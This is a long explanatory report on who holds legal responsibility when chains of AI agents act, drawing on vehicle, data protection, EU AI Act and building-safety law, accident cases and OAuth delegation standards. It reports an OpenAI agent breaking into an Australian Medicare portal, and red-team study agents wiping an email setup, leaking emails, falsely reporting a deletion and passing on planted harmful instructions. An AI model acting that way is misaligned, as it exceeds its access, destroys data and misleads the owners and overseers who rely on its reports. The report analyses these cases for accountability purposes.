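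A self-driving car may contain cameras, maps and driving software from a dozen firms. One entity must satisfy the regulator that it can answer for all of them, and supplying a part does not by itself give the other firms a role under the Act. If the developer replaces one program with three that split the driving between them, the role-holder stays the same. The Act addresses the problem of many hands by requiring one company to accept responsibility for a vehicle before it can be authorised.

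The Act also regulates the handoff from software to person. When the user-in-charge must take over driving, the car must issue a "transition demand", a warning that the person can perceive and that gives them enough time to prepare. Their immunity lasts until that time runs out. The car must also be able to cope safely if they fail to respond. An investigator with the vehicle's records should therefore be able to establish whether the human had become the driver at any given moment. Most handoffs from an AI agent to a member of staff have no legally defined point at which responsibility passes to the person.

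Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the authorisation and licensing schemes depend on further regulations and are scheduled to be operating in the second half of 2027. The government planned to allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. There is no known case yet of an authorised company answering for a car's driving.

The model may also be hard to transfer to agents that do office work. Reed and colleagues observe that regulation of self-driving vehicles concentrates on testing and certification before use, and is so specific to the activity that general conclusions are hard to draw. A regulator can test a car against the Highway Code, but there is no equivalent for an agent that may book appointments one week and draft contracts the next. A pipeline that only handles CT requests might be narrow enough for such a test.

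### Controllers, processors and tools

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which exists in similar EU and UK versions, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Either may be an individual or an organisation. An NHS trust is the controller of its patients' records, and a company that hosts them for the trust is a processor.

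In data protection law, the role closest to a named duty-holder is the data protection officer, whom public bodies such as trusts must appoint. The officer advises the trust and monitors compliance, but the trust remains responsible for it. The UK version of the law also gives people a right to human intervention after certain significant decisions that software made without meaningful human involvement. If a patient asks, the trust must provide a human, but it can choose whom.

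A controller can't defend itself by saying that its agent acted unexpectedly. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing to use an AI agent is itself a decision about the purposes and means of processing, so the controller is responsible for the agent's acts. They cite the Dutch tax authority, whose scoring system flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument and held that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

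In practice the duty is less absolute than it looks. Regulators often go easier on organisations that followed official guidance, and Reed and colleagues think the resulting standard resembles due diligence. They also point out that organisations have an incentive to monitor their AI as little as possible, because close monitoring produces evidence against them and minimal monitoring lets them plausibly claim ignorance.

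Under Article 28, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages another processor. If that authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about each processor it intends to add, so that the controller can object. In either case, it must impose the same data protection obligations on the new processor by contract. If the new processor fails to meet them, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller. A sub-processor three steps down the chain should therefore be bound by the same obligations that the trust, as controller, placed on the first processor.

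A processor has to be a person or an organisation separate from the controller, so a sub-agent cannot itself be a sub-processor, even though both receive delegated work. The roles depend on who operates the agents. If the hospital ran all five agents of its CT pipeline on its own computers, they would be its tools and there would be no processor. If the vendor hosted them, the vendor would be a single processor using five tools. If the vendor's agents sent patients' details to the model developer's servers, the developer would normally become a sub-processor, and the trust would have to authorise it.

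So the number of role-holders depends on how many organisations handle the data, not on the number of agents. A vendor could add twenty sub-agents to its own system without creating a new role, but could create one by moving an agent to another company's computers. As in the dispute over whose servers contacted Amazon, this is an odd result if the list of roles is meant to track where decisions are made.

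A processor that goes beyond its instructions and decides why or how to use the data counts as a controller for that use. If the vendor kept patients' scans to train a new product, it would owe patients a controller's duties. The rule is harder to apply if the vendor's agent starts using records for something that neither the trust nor the vendor chose. By Reed and colleagues' reasoning, the party that decided to use the agent is responsible for it, but in this case the trust and the vendor both decided to use it.

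In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commission (still usually called the ICO), emphasised that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or use. But in July, according to Reed and colleagues, the ICO's main AI guidance still covered only systems that predate generative AI, and its work on autonomous AI was at the research or consultation stage.

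In the autumn the ICO turned to agents that act for consumers, working with the FCA, the competition regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers with their expectations of firms that launch such agents (DRCF, 2026).

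Personal agents are hard to fit into a list of roles. Data protection law exempts people who process data for purely personal or household purposes, so a patient who sends an agent to reschedule a scan would usually be neither controller nor processor. The company that runs the agent may well be a controller or a processor, depending on how much it decides about the processing.

### Providers, deployers and overseers under the EU AI Act

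The EU AI Act doesn't apply to a purely British hospital or lender, but it comes closest to listing roles for AI itself. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority in the course of professional activity. The Act also includes roles for importers and distributors. Reed and colleagues warn that the AI industry often calls the Act's deployer the "user" and reserves "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model for others.

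Most of the duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants, and many that are medical devices. The provider must document the system, have its conformity assessed and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, keep logs and watch for problems.

Article 26(2) also requires the deployer to assign human oversight to "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so neither a company nor a supervising AI agent can fill the role. The authority requirement rules out a junior employee who can see that a decision is wrong but has no power to stop it.

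Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act binds the deployer, which faces a fine if it assigns no suitable overseer, so the overseer isn't a duty-holder in the sense that a radiology operator is. The Act imposes no separate penalty on an overseer who pays no attention, though their employer might discipline them. It doesn't expressly require the deployer to publish or register the overseer's name, and a well-kept rota might be enough to identify them.

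Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to information about what is happening, authority, and procedures for escalating problems. Article 26(2) covers authority, and its reference to "support" may cover some of the rest. Access is harder to secure in a pipeline, where the decisive event may have been an earlier handoff and another company may control the logs. Reed and colleagues argue more broadly that such detailed rules encourage box-ticking. A regulator can check whether a deployer assigned an overseer without finding out whether the assignment made anyone safer.

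Roles can change. Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

1. puts its own name or trademark on the system
2. makes a substantial modification to the system, which remains high-risk
3. changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, though it must normally co-operate with the new provider. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose.

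The Act never mentions AI agents, and the closest official guidance is about models. In July 2025 the European Commission suggested that a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider of it only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing instructions for an agent or giving it new tools involves no training, so it wouldn't meet that test. There is no comparable threshold for deciding whether adding an agent substantially modifies a whole system.

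The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Under the original text, most of the high-risk duties, including those in Article 26, were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

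### A lender's orchestrator calls another firm's agent

Suppose an Irish lender buys an orchestrator that assesses loan applications, and the high-risk duties apply. To check an applicant's income, the orchestrator calls an agent that a second company runs and sells as a general tool for summarising documents. The applicant is on maternity leave, but the agent reports her reduced salary as a job loss, and the orchestrator refuses the loan.

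| Party | Role under the EU AI Act | Role under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Deployer | Controller |
| Vendor of the orchestrator | Provider of a high-risk system | Processor, if it hosts the orchestrator |
| Second company | Provider of a system that isn't high-risk by itself | Processor for the lender, or sub-processor for the vendor |
| The two agents | None | None |

The table covers the case in which the vendor planned the connection. The vendor would then have assessed the orchestrator and the document agent together, and Article 25(4) would require a written agreement in which the second company promises the vendor the information and technical access it needs. The refusal would be an error in the vendor's system, and the lender, as deployer, would have to deal with it.

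If the lender's own staff had connected the document agent later, a tool for summarising documents would now be helping to decide who gets credit, which could count as a change of purpose under Article 25. The connection might also be a substantial modification of the orchestrator. Either would make the lender a provider, and it would need to do a conformity assessment. Its staff may not have realised this when they added what looked like a plug-in.

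The orchestrator might also have found the document agent by itself in an online directory. Article 25 applies to someone who modifies a system or changes its purpose, and here no person decided to do either. A court could treat the orchestrator's choice as the lender's, as Reed and colleagues would in data protection law. The lender could reply that the vendor sold a system designed to recruit other agents, so the vendor must have foreseen that it would do so. But if the vendor's assessment covered any agent the orchestrator might find, the vendor can't have examined most of them. A sensible vendor would restrict the orchestrator to agents the vendor had tested.

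Data protection law points to the same solution. The second company needs a contract that meets Article 28 before it receives the applicant's bank statements. If the vendor engages the company, the lender must also have authorised this, either specifically or after notice and a chance to object. An orchestrator that picks a company and sends it the documents within a second leaves no time for these steps. The breach would occur when the documents were sent, even if the company returned a perfect summary.

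The second company's role would grow if its agent returned a credit score instead of a summary. In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German agency that scored people's likelihood of repaying loans was itself making an automated decision about a person when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in the person's legal protection, since the lender might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated. The operator of an agent in the middle of a chain can therefore be the legal decision-maker if those further along mostly follow the agent's output.

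A British lender would face the same questions under the UK GDPR, except where British courts or legislation have changed the rules. It would also have a senior manager responsible for lending, and under the FCA's November guidance neither the firm nor the manager could shift compliance to the vendor or the second company. The manager would have to show that they took reasonable steps, and it would be hard to argue that letting an orchestrator choose its own suppliers was one.

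Under Article 26(2), the Irish lender must also assign a person to oversee the system, perhaps a credit officer with the power to reverse refusals. The officer sees an application with the note "applicant unemployed" and a refusal that follows from it. The payslips that would reveal the mistake may be in the lender's files, but the record of how the document agent read them is on the second company's servers, and the officer has no reason to ask for it unless the applicant complains.

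## Cases in which no person clearly held the duty

The credit officer in the loan example has a role under the EU AI Act but little chance of spotting the mistake. In past accidents, duties failed in other ways. The deadliest involved no AI and happened in an industry where the law already listed roles.

### The Grenfell Tower fire

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in west London. In the early hours of 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. Building Design's *Grenfell Inquiry report* identifies the combustible cladding panels as the primary cause. Builders had fixed them to the tower during a refurbishment that ended in 2016.

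The Building Regulations 2010 required the outside walls to adequately resist the spread of fire, and the council's building control department had to check that the work complied. The separate Construction (Design and Management) Regulations set out roles for a client, designers, a principal contractor and a co-ordinator. A 2015 version replaced the co-ordinator with a principal designer. But these roles mainly protected building workers and the people who would later clean and maintain the tower. Nobody in them had overall responsibility for whether the finished walls were safe for residents.

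The client was the Tenant Management Organisation, which ran the council's housing. It hired Studio E as architect, Exova as fire engineer and then Rydon as principal contractor. Rydon took over Studio E's contract and gave the cladding work to a specialist firm, Harley.

The public inquiry's Phase 2 report (2024) found that everyone who helped choose the wall materials thought somebody else was responsible for the materials' safety. Studio E relied on Harley's specialist knowledge. Harley thought others, and ultimately building control, would make sure the design was safe. Rydon was not sure which of its contractors was responsible for which part of the work. Building control approved the project without properly examining the materials.

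The clearest example is the report by Exova, the fire engineer. In 2013 Exova wrote that the refurbishment would not make it easier for fire to spread over the outside of the building, and that a later version of the report would confirm this. Exova never produced the later version, Rydon did not ask for it, and the client did not insist on it. Because the project nominally had a fire engineer, any of the other firms could have assumed that Exova had checked the walls.

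The firms kept blaming one another during the Inquiry. ITV's *Grenfell Tower final report* (2024) quotes the Inquiry's lead lawyer, Richard Millett, describing a "merry-go-round of buck-passing". Kingspan, which made some of the insulation, said its product was only 5% of the insulation in the tower, that builders had used it without the company's knowledge, and that the cladding was the main reason the fire spread so fast.

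The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that all the deaths were avoidable. Its list of those who failed the residents includes the government, the council, the Tenant Management Organisation, the manufacturers, the bodies that certified the materials, the architect, the contractors and the fire engineer. The Inquiry described the fire as "the culmination of decades of failure" by central government and other responsible bodies, as quoted in Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell*.

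However, an inquiry cannot convict anyone or award damages. About 900 bereaved relatives, survivors and residents settled civil claims in 2023 for around £150 million. In May 2024 the Metropolitan Police said they were investigating 58 people and 19 companies and organisations, and that they did not expect prosecutors to decide on charges before the end of 2026. Studio E, one of the main duty-holders, went into liquidation in 2020 and in practice no longer exists.

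### The accountable person

Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, which creates a new duty-holder, the accountable person, for occupied residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. The accountable person is whoever owns or is legally obliged to repair the building's common parts, including its structure and exterior. They must assess the risks of fire spread and structural failure, take all reasonable steps to control them, and report serious incidents to the regulator.

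A building can have several accountable persons, who must co-operate. The one responsible for the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person, who must also register the building and write a report on how they are managing the risks. For a council block like Grenfell, the principal accountable person would most likely be the council.

The role comes with the property, so it requires no appointment and can hardly be vacant. If the owners disagree about which of them holds it, a tribunal can decide before anything goes wrong. A pipeline has no equivalent of a freehold, but a law could likewise automatically assign a duty to whichever organisation sets the pipeline's goal.

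The accountable person can be a company or a council. The bill originally also required a building safety manager to handle safety day to day, but ministers dropped that role, partly because leaseholders would have had to pay for it. Under the Act, every tall block therefore has a duty-holder, but it may not be a named individual.

The accountable person would not have chosen the cladding, because the role concerns buildings that people already live in. Regulations that took effect in October 2023 require the client, principal designer and principal contractor to see that building work complies with building regulations, including those on fire. These duties fill the gap in the older list of roles, which was designed around a different danger.

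### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driving seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on a phone.

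The NTSB also examined the software:

- The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crossing.
- It changed its classification several times, and each time it discarded its record of how she had been moving, so it could not predict her path.
- It recognised that a crash was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, but then waited for a second, because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms.

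Vasquez had the same legal duties as any other motorist, and Uber's rules banned using a phone at the wheel. Uber's duties were much vaguer. No law required the company to put anyone in charge of assessing the risks of its tests, and federal guidance on testing was voluntary. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

Uber relied on the driver to handle whatever the software could not, including emergencies during the one-second delay, when the car gave no warning. In the autumn of 2017, it reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one. Arizona largely left safety to the companies that tested there. Vasquez may have come to rely on the car, since people who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention.

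In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers, and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with some of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

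Vasquez, the worker nearest to the accident, was therefore the only person convicted. The conviction is not obviously unjust, since the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. But Vasquez had not chosen the delay, removed the second employee or decided that the software did not need to account for pedestrians in the road.

Uber suspended its tests for about nine months, resumed them with two employees in each car, and later sold its self-driving unit. The NTSB recommended that the federal government require companies to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act would not have helped Vasquez, because it doesn't treat a car that needs constant supervision as self-driving.

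### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried another health agency's website, without success, then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

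OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patients' records or other personal information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent reached four government systems in all.

News of the breach travelled slowly, both inside OpenAI and inside the government:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
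| 12 August or earlier | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency |
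| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

Australian law prohibits breaking into computers, but the main offences depend on what a person intended and knew, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agent to enter the portal. The duty to tell the government was even less clear. The ministers called the company's disclosure inadequate, but the government's review later recommended that the government consider making such reports compulsory, which implies that no general duty to report existed.

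The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet show what else the government thought might be missing. Officials were to examine AI firms' duties to notify and co-operate, the government's own roles and escalation routes, and whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient. Including the government's own arrangements was sensible. OpenAI sent the email at least 29 days after recording the breach, and it took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

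Less evidence exists here than at Grenfell that each party thought another held the duty. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI explained it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared its early findings. The company sent the email to a public inbox, which left whoever was checking the inbox to recognise how serious the matter was. Services Australia had set up the inbox for tips about possible weaknesses, and a daily check is reasonable for that purpose.

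OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. The company will not face criminal penalties, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether this was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law.

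On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Bot Mutiny, it is considering duties for AI companies to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
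- publish their safety and security frameworks
- keep up with changes to the standards

The Australian government intends to introduce legislation in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the published review does not itself create a duty or set a start date for one.

The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company is responsible for developing a model that behaves harmfully and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would suit the Medicare case well because OpenAI both developed the model and ran the agent. In the CT pipeline, it would apply to the model developer but apparently not to the hospital or the vendor, although both shape what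 the agents do.

The proposed offence is also aimed at companies. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run them to be criminally liable, arguing that AI companies are too rich for fines to matter. The closest Australian authorities have come to requiring a named person is non-binding guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises government bodies and large organisations to appoint "a named executive" to be accountable for the risks from their own use of AI and from attackers who use it.

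### Agents with owners who were not watching

The agent in the Medicare case had a single company behind it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied agents that could take instructions from several people. They set up six agents, two running on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5. Each had its own virtual computer, had access to email and Discord, and could run commands and edit its own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

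The study's roles come from its own design, not from law. An owner sets up an agent and can change or revoke its permissions. A provider supplies the underlying model. A non-owner is anyone else who communicates with the agent. These definitions establish who has power over the agent, but they don't require anyone to check what it does.

In one episode, a non-owner emailed an agent called Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, the non-owner asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails because nobody had finished setting one up. It offered to reset its entire email account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and the non-owner approved twice. Ash then wiped its local email settings, so its owner could no longer use it for email and had to reinstall the software. Ash reported that it had deleted the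 original message, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email company's website.

Several people contributed to this outcome. The non-owner requested the deletion and approved the reset. The owner was not consulted but had given the agent broad powers over an incomplete system. The provider had trained the model to weigh a stranger's secret against its owner's interests in ways that neither the owner nor the non-owner could predict. Another agent then made things slightly worse by adding Ash to a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, which Ash had not done.

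In other episodes, agents disclosed personal information. After a non-owner claimed to be in a hurry, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine messages that had nothing to do with him. An agent called Jarvis refused a direct request for a social security number, but handed over the whole email containing it when the same person asked for the email. The researchers had invented the owner and his details, so no real person lost anything.

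The study also documents unsafe practices passing from one agent to another. In one case, a non-owner persuaded an agent to follow a set of rules in an online document. The non-owner later edited the document to include harmful instructions, and the agent shared it with a second agent. The second agent's owner had not spoken to the person who wrote the rules and may not have known they existed.

Shapira and colleagues ask whether the person who requested the leaked emails or whoever set up the agent without enough safeguards is responsible for the leak, and leave the question open. If this happened in an organisation, data protection law would partly answer it, because the organisation would be the controller of its customers' data. But the law would not identify which employee should have restricted the agent's access to the mailbox.

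The researchers were trying to cause failures, and had given the agents far more freedom than a careful hospital would. The study shows that such failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do, and newer models may well resist some of these tricks. But a better model would not settle who is supposed to check a stranger's request. The researchers judged that the agents could carry out simple tasks alone but could not reliably recognise when to hand a decision to their owner, who cannot carry out a duty to decide if the question never reaches them.

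### Companies that answer for their software anyway

Someone can be held responsible for software even when no law lists the right roles. The standard example is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

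Air Canada owed its customers a duty to take reasonable care that what it told them was accurate. No law gave a particular employee the job of checking the chatbot's answers. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page that the chatbot had linked to. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission".

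The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had no reason to expect customers to check one part of it against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. Unlike the Australian tax office in *Pintarich*, Air Canada could not avoid responsibility for its software's statement by showing that no human had decided to make it.

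California has since written a similar idea into statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against those who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm. Defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

Moffatt wanted the money back, and for that purpose it made no difference that no employee had a duty to check the chatbot. Holding the company liable also leaves it free to choose the best person to check it.

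But the approach has limits. In a pipeline with several suppliers, AB 316 would stop a hospital, a vendor and a model developer from blaming the AI, but each could blame the other two. That resembles Grenfell, where every party could name another that should have noticed the danger. In addition, Moffatt's case worked out well partly because a refund of an air fare could fully repair the harm, but a court can't undo a missed cancer or an unnecessary dose of radiation.

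### No role, an empty role or a role without control

The failures in these cases differ, and each needs a different remedy.

| Failure | Example | Equivalent in the CT pipeline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role existed | No general duty required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach | An agent wrongly refuses a scan | Create the duty |
| A role stood empty | Nobody completed the fire engineer's work at Grenfell | A request has no referrer because it goes straight from the drafting agent to radiology | Fill the role, or make someone perform its duties by default |
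| The holder lacked control | Vasquez could not change the software's delay or restore the second employee | The radiographer cannot tell that an agent skipped the justification | Give the holder more control, or move the duty to someone who has it |

Some cases involve more than one failure. In the Tempe crash, the driver was overloaded, no law had given anyone at Uber the task of assessing the risks, and the second seat in the car was empty. Prosecuting Vasquez, the driver, addressed none of these problems. Putting a second employee back in the car helped with watching the road, but it would not have made the software better at recognising pedestrians.

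Grenfell also shows that a role can go unfilled even when an organisation chart has a name in it. The project had an architect, a fire engineer and a building inspector, each with the knowledge or the power to ask about the panels. Lack of control was a smaller problem than their belief that somebody else was responsible for asking. A hospital could easily repeat this by naming a referrer, a practitioner and an operator for its pipeline without telling each of them which agent's work they must check.

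Under the construction regulations of 2015, a client that fails to appoint a principal designer must perform the principal designer's duties itself. The extra work gives the client a good reason to appoint someone. British medical radiation law is stricter and forbids a scan that no practitioner has justified. This protects the patient only if the radiographer can find out whether a practitioner justified the scan, which in a pipeline depends on what the software recorded.

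## What agent software records about delegation

"Role" is also the name of a setting in the software that developers use to build pipelines. One example from PraisonAI, a framework for connecting agents, gives an agent the role "Customer service manager", the goal "Handle escalations" and the backstory "Experienced in conflict resolution". CrewAI, a better-known framework, uses the same three fields. The text in these fields becomes part of the model's instructions. It can change how the model behaves, but the "manager" in this example doesn't manage anyone, and a developer could make another agent the manager by editing a line of text.

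A hospital could likewise give its checking agent the role "practitioner". The law would still require a registered health care professional to justify the scan, but a radiographer who saw "practitioner" in the pipeline's logs might assume that one had done so.

The word "responsible" can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to have one agent call others as helpers when the main agent should "stay responsible for the final answer". This means only that the main agent writes the answer, and doesn't specify who must correct it if it is wrong.

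### What a handoff passes on

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, represents a handoff as a tool the model can use. OpenAI's *Handoffs* gives the example of a customer service system with a refund agent, where the first agent has a tool called "transfer_to_refund_agent". The developer authorises the possible kinds of transfer in advance, but the model chooses whether to make one during each conversation, without a person authorising that particular transfer.

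According to OpenAI, the receiving agent gets the whole conversation so far unless the developer adds a filter. Filters keep the recipient's context short, and one of PraisonAI's examples passes on only the last three messages. With that filter, a doctor's mention of an earlier scan four messages back would not reach the receiving agent. Even an unfiltered handoff would omit the letter about the earlier scan if the drafting agent in the CT pipeline had never opened it.

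Docker's *Handoff Tool* distinguishes a handoff, in which the second agent takes over the conversation with the user, from a delegated task, in which the second agent returns its result to the first. An investigator needs to know which one a pipeline used, because with a delegated task the user may see only the first agent's version of the second agent's work.

PraisonAI lets developers record transfers between agents by adding a function that runs at each handoff. In its example, the function logs the names of the two agents but no person's name.

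A person can intervene at several points. In OpenAI's toolkit, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, so that the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the agent's use of it. CrewAI can ask a person to comment on an agent's output before it treats the task as finished. In the CT pipeline, a pause before the software sends instructions to the scanner would let a person prevent the radiation dose, but a review of the finished report would come too late. The developer must also decide whether to store the approver's name and legal role, though even a complete entry would not show whether the approver had read the request.

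Without such pauses, an instruction can pass through many agents before anyone questions it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a model generally carries out any request that does not trigger its safety filters. In a long chain, each agent may therefore act as an "unthinking router" and pass a small misunderstanding to the next. They want agents to stop and ask a human when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and they propose stricter "liability firebreaks" for tasks that nobody can undo. But an agent can recognise an ambiguity only if it has enough context, and the settings agent in the CT pipeline would see a clear, approved request.

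### A doctor's permission in the hands of a sub-agent

An agent needs permission as well as a task to open a patient's record. Many systems grant this permission through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The program receives a token, a digital pass that it presents to the system it needs to use.

A chain of programs needs a chain of tokens. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, sets out how a program can trade one token for another before it calls the next system. Suppose a ward doctor asks the orchestrator to prepare a CT request:

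1. The doctor logs in, and the hospital's authorisation server issues a token with the doctor as its subject.
2. The orchestrator sends the server two tokens, the doctor's and one that identifies the orchestrator. It receives a new token whose subject is still the doctor and whose "act" claim (short for "actor") names the orchestrator.
3. The orchestrator calls the drafting agent and passes on the new token. The drafting agent sends it to the server together with a token that identifies the drafting agent.
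4. The server issues a third token, which the drafting agent shows to the patient record system.

The third token would contain something like this:

```
{
  "sub": "ward-doctor@hospital.example",
  "scope": "read-records",
  "act": {
    "sub": "drafting-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" claim names the program acting now, and the inner one names the program that acted before it. In a longer chain, the earliest actor would be the most deeply nested.

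When the record system decides whether to grant access, it must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The system therefore can't refuse the drafting agent for having been called by an unfamiliar program, though an investigator could read the inner claims afterwards. Similarly, if a radiologist's name appeared only among the earlier actors, a scanner could not rely on it to confirm that somebody had justified the scan. The hospital would have to put the radiologist's authorisation in a top-level claim of its own design.

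The server doesn't have to issue a token that names both the doctor and the software. If the orchestrator sends only the doctor's token, the new token names only the doctor, which Jones calls impersonation. The record system can't detect from that token that software is acting, so an audit might show the doctor opening four hundred records in a minute. For privacy, the standard also allows a pseudonym in place of the user's identity, so identifying a person from a token may require a further record that links the pseudonym to them.

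Exchanging a token doesn't create a lasting link between the old one and the new one. If the hospital withdrew the doctor's access, the drafting agent's token could keep working until it expired, unless the hospital had built a way to cancel it. Short lifetimes reduce the problem, and the token in one of Jones's examples lasts one minute.

When the token names both parties, it is good evidence of whose access the agents used and which program used it. It is weak evidence that the doctor performed a referrer's duty, because giving software permission to read records is different from reading the finished request and adopting it.

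### Proposals for a more reliable chain

Engineers are trying to improve these records through individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The IETF has not adopted these drafts as standards.

In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2020 standard permits nested actors but doesn't define how to preserve and validate the path from one exchange to the next. In their June draft, which expires on 17 December 2026, they propose six formats, including ones that disclose the full chain, part of it, or only the actor. The choice of format matters when agents belong to different companies. A hospital may not want a supplier to see every program it runs, but an investigator would want the whole chain.

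*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe each actor and classify it by type. This would help with a token that names "radiology-2", which could be a person, a program or a shared account. McGuinness's companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts*, explains that a system receiving a chain of actors currently has to trust that the issuer of the latest token copied the earlier entries faithfully. The draft would add signed evidence from the earlier steps so that the recipient could check them independently.

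The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its core research priorities include agent identity and authentication, according to Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog in 2026. A NIST concept paper considers how to adapt existing identity standards to systems with several agents. As she describes it, the work concerns which agent is acting and what it may do. The IETF drafts have a similar focus. They would make it harder to dispute which programs took part, but none would establish who is accountable for the result.

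### Sponsors and payment mandates

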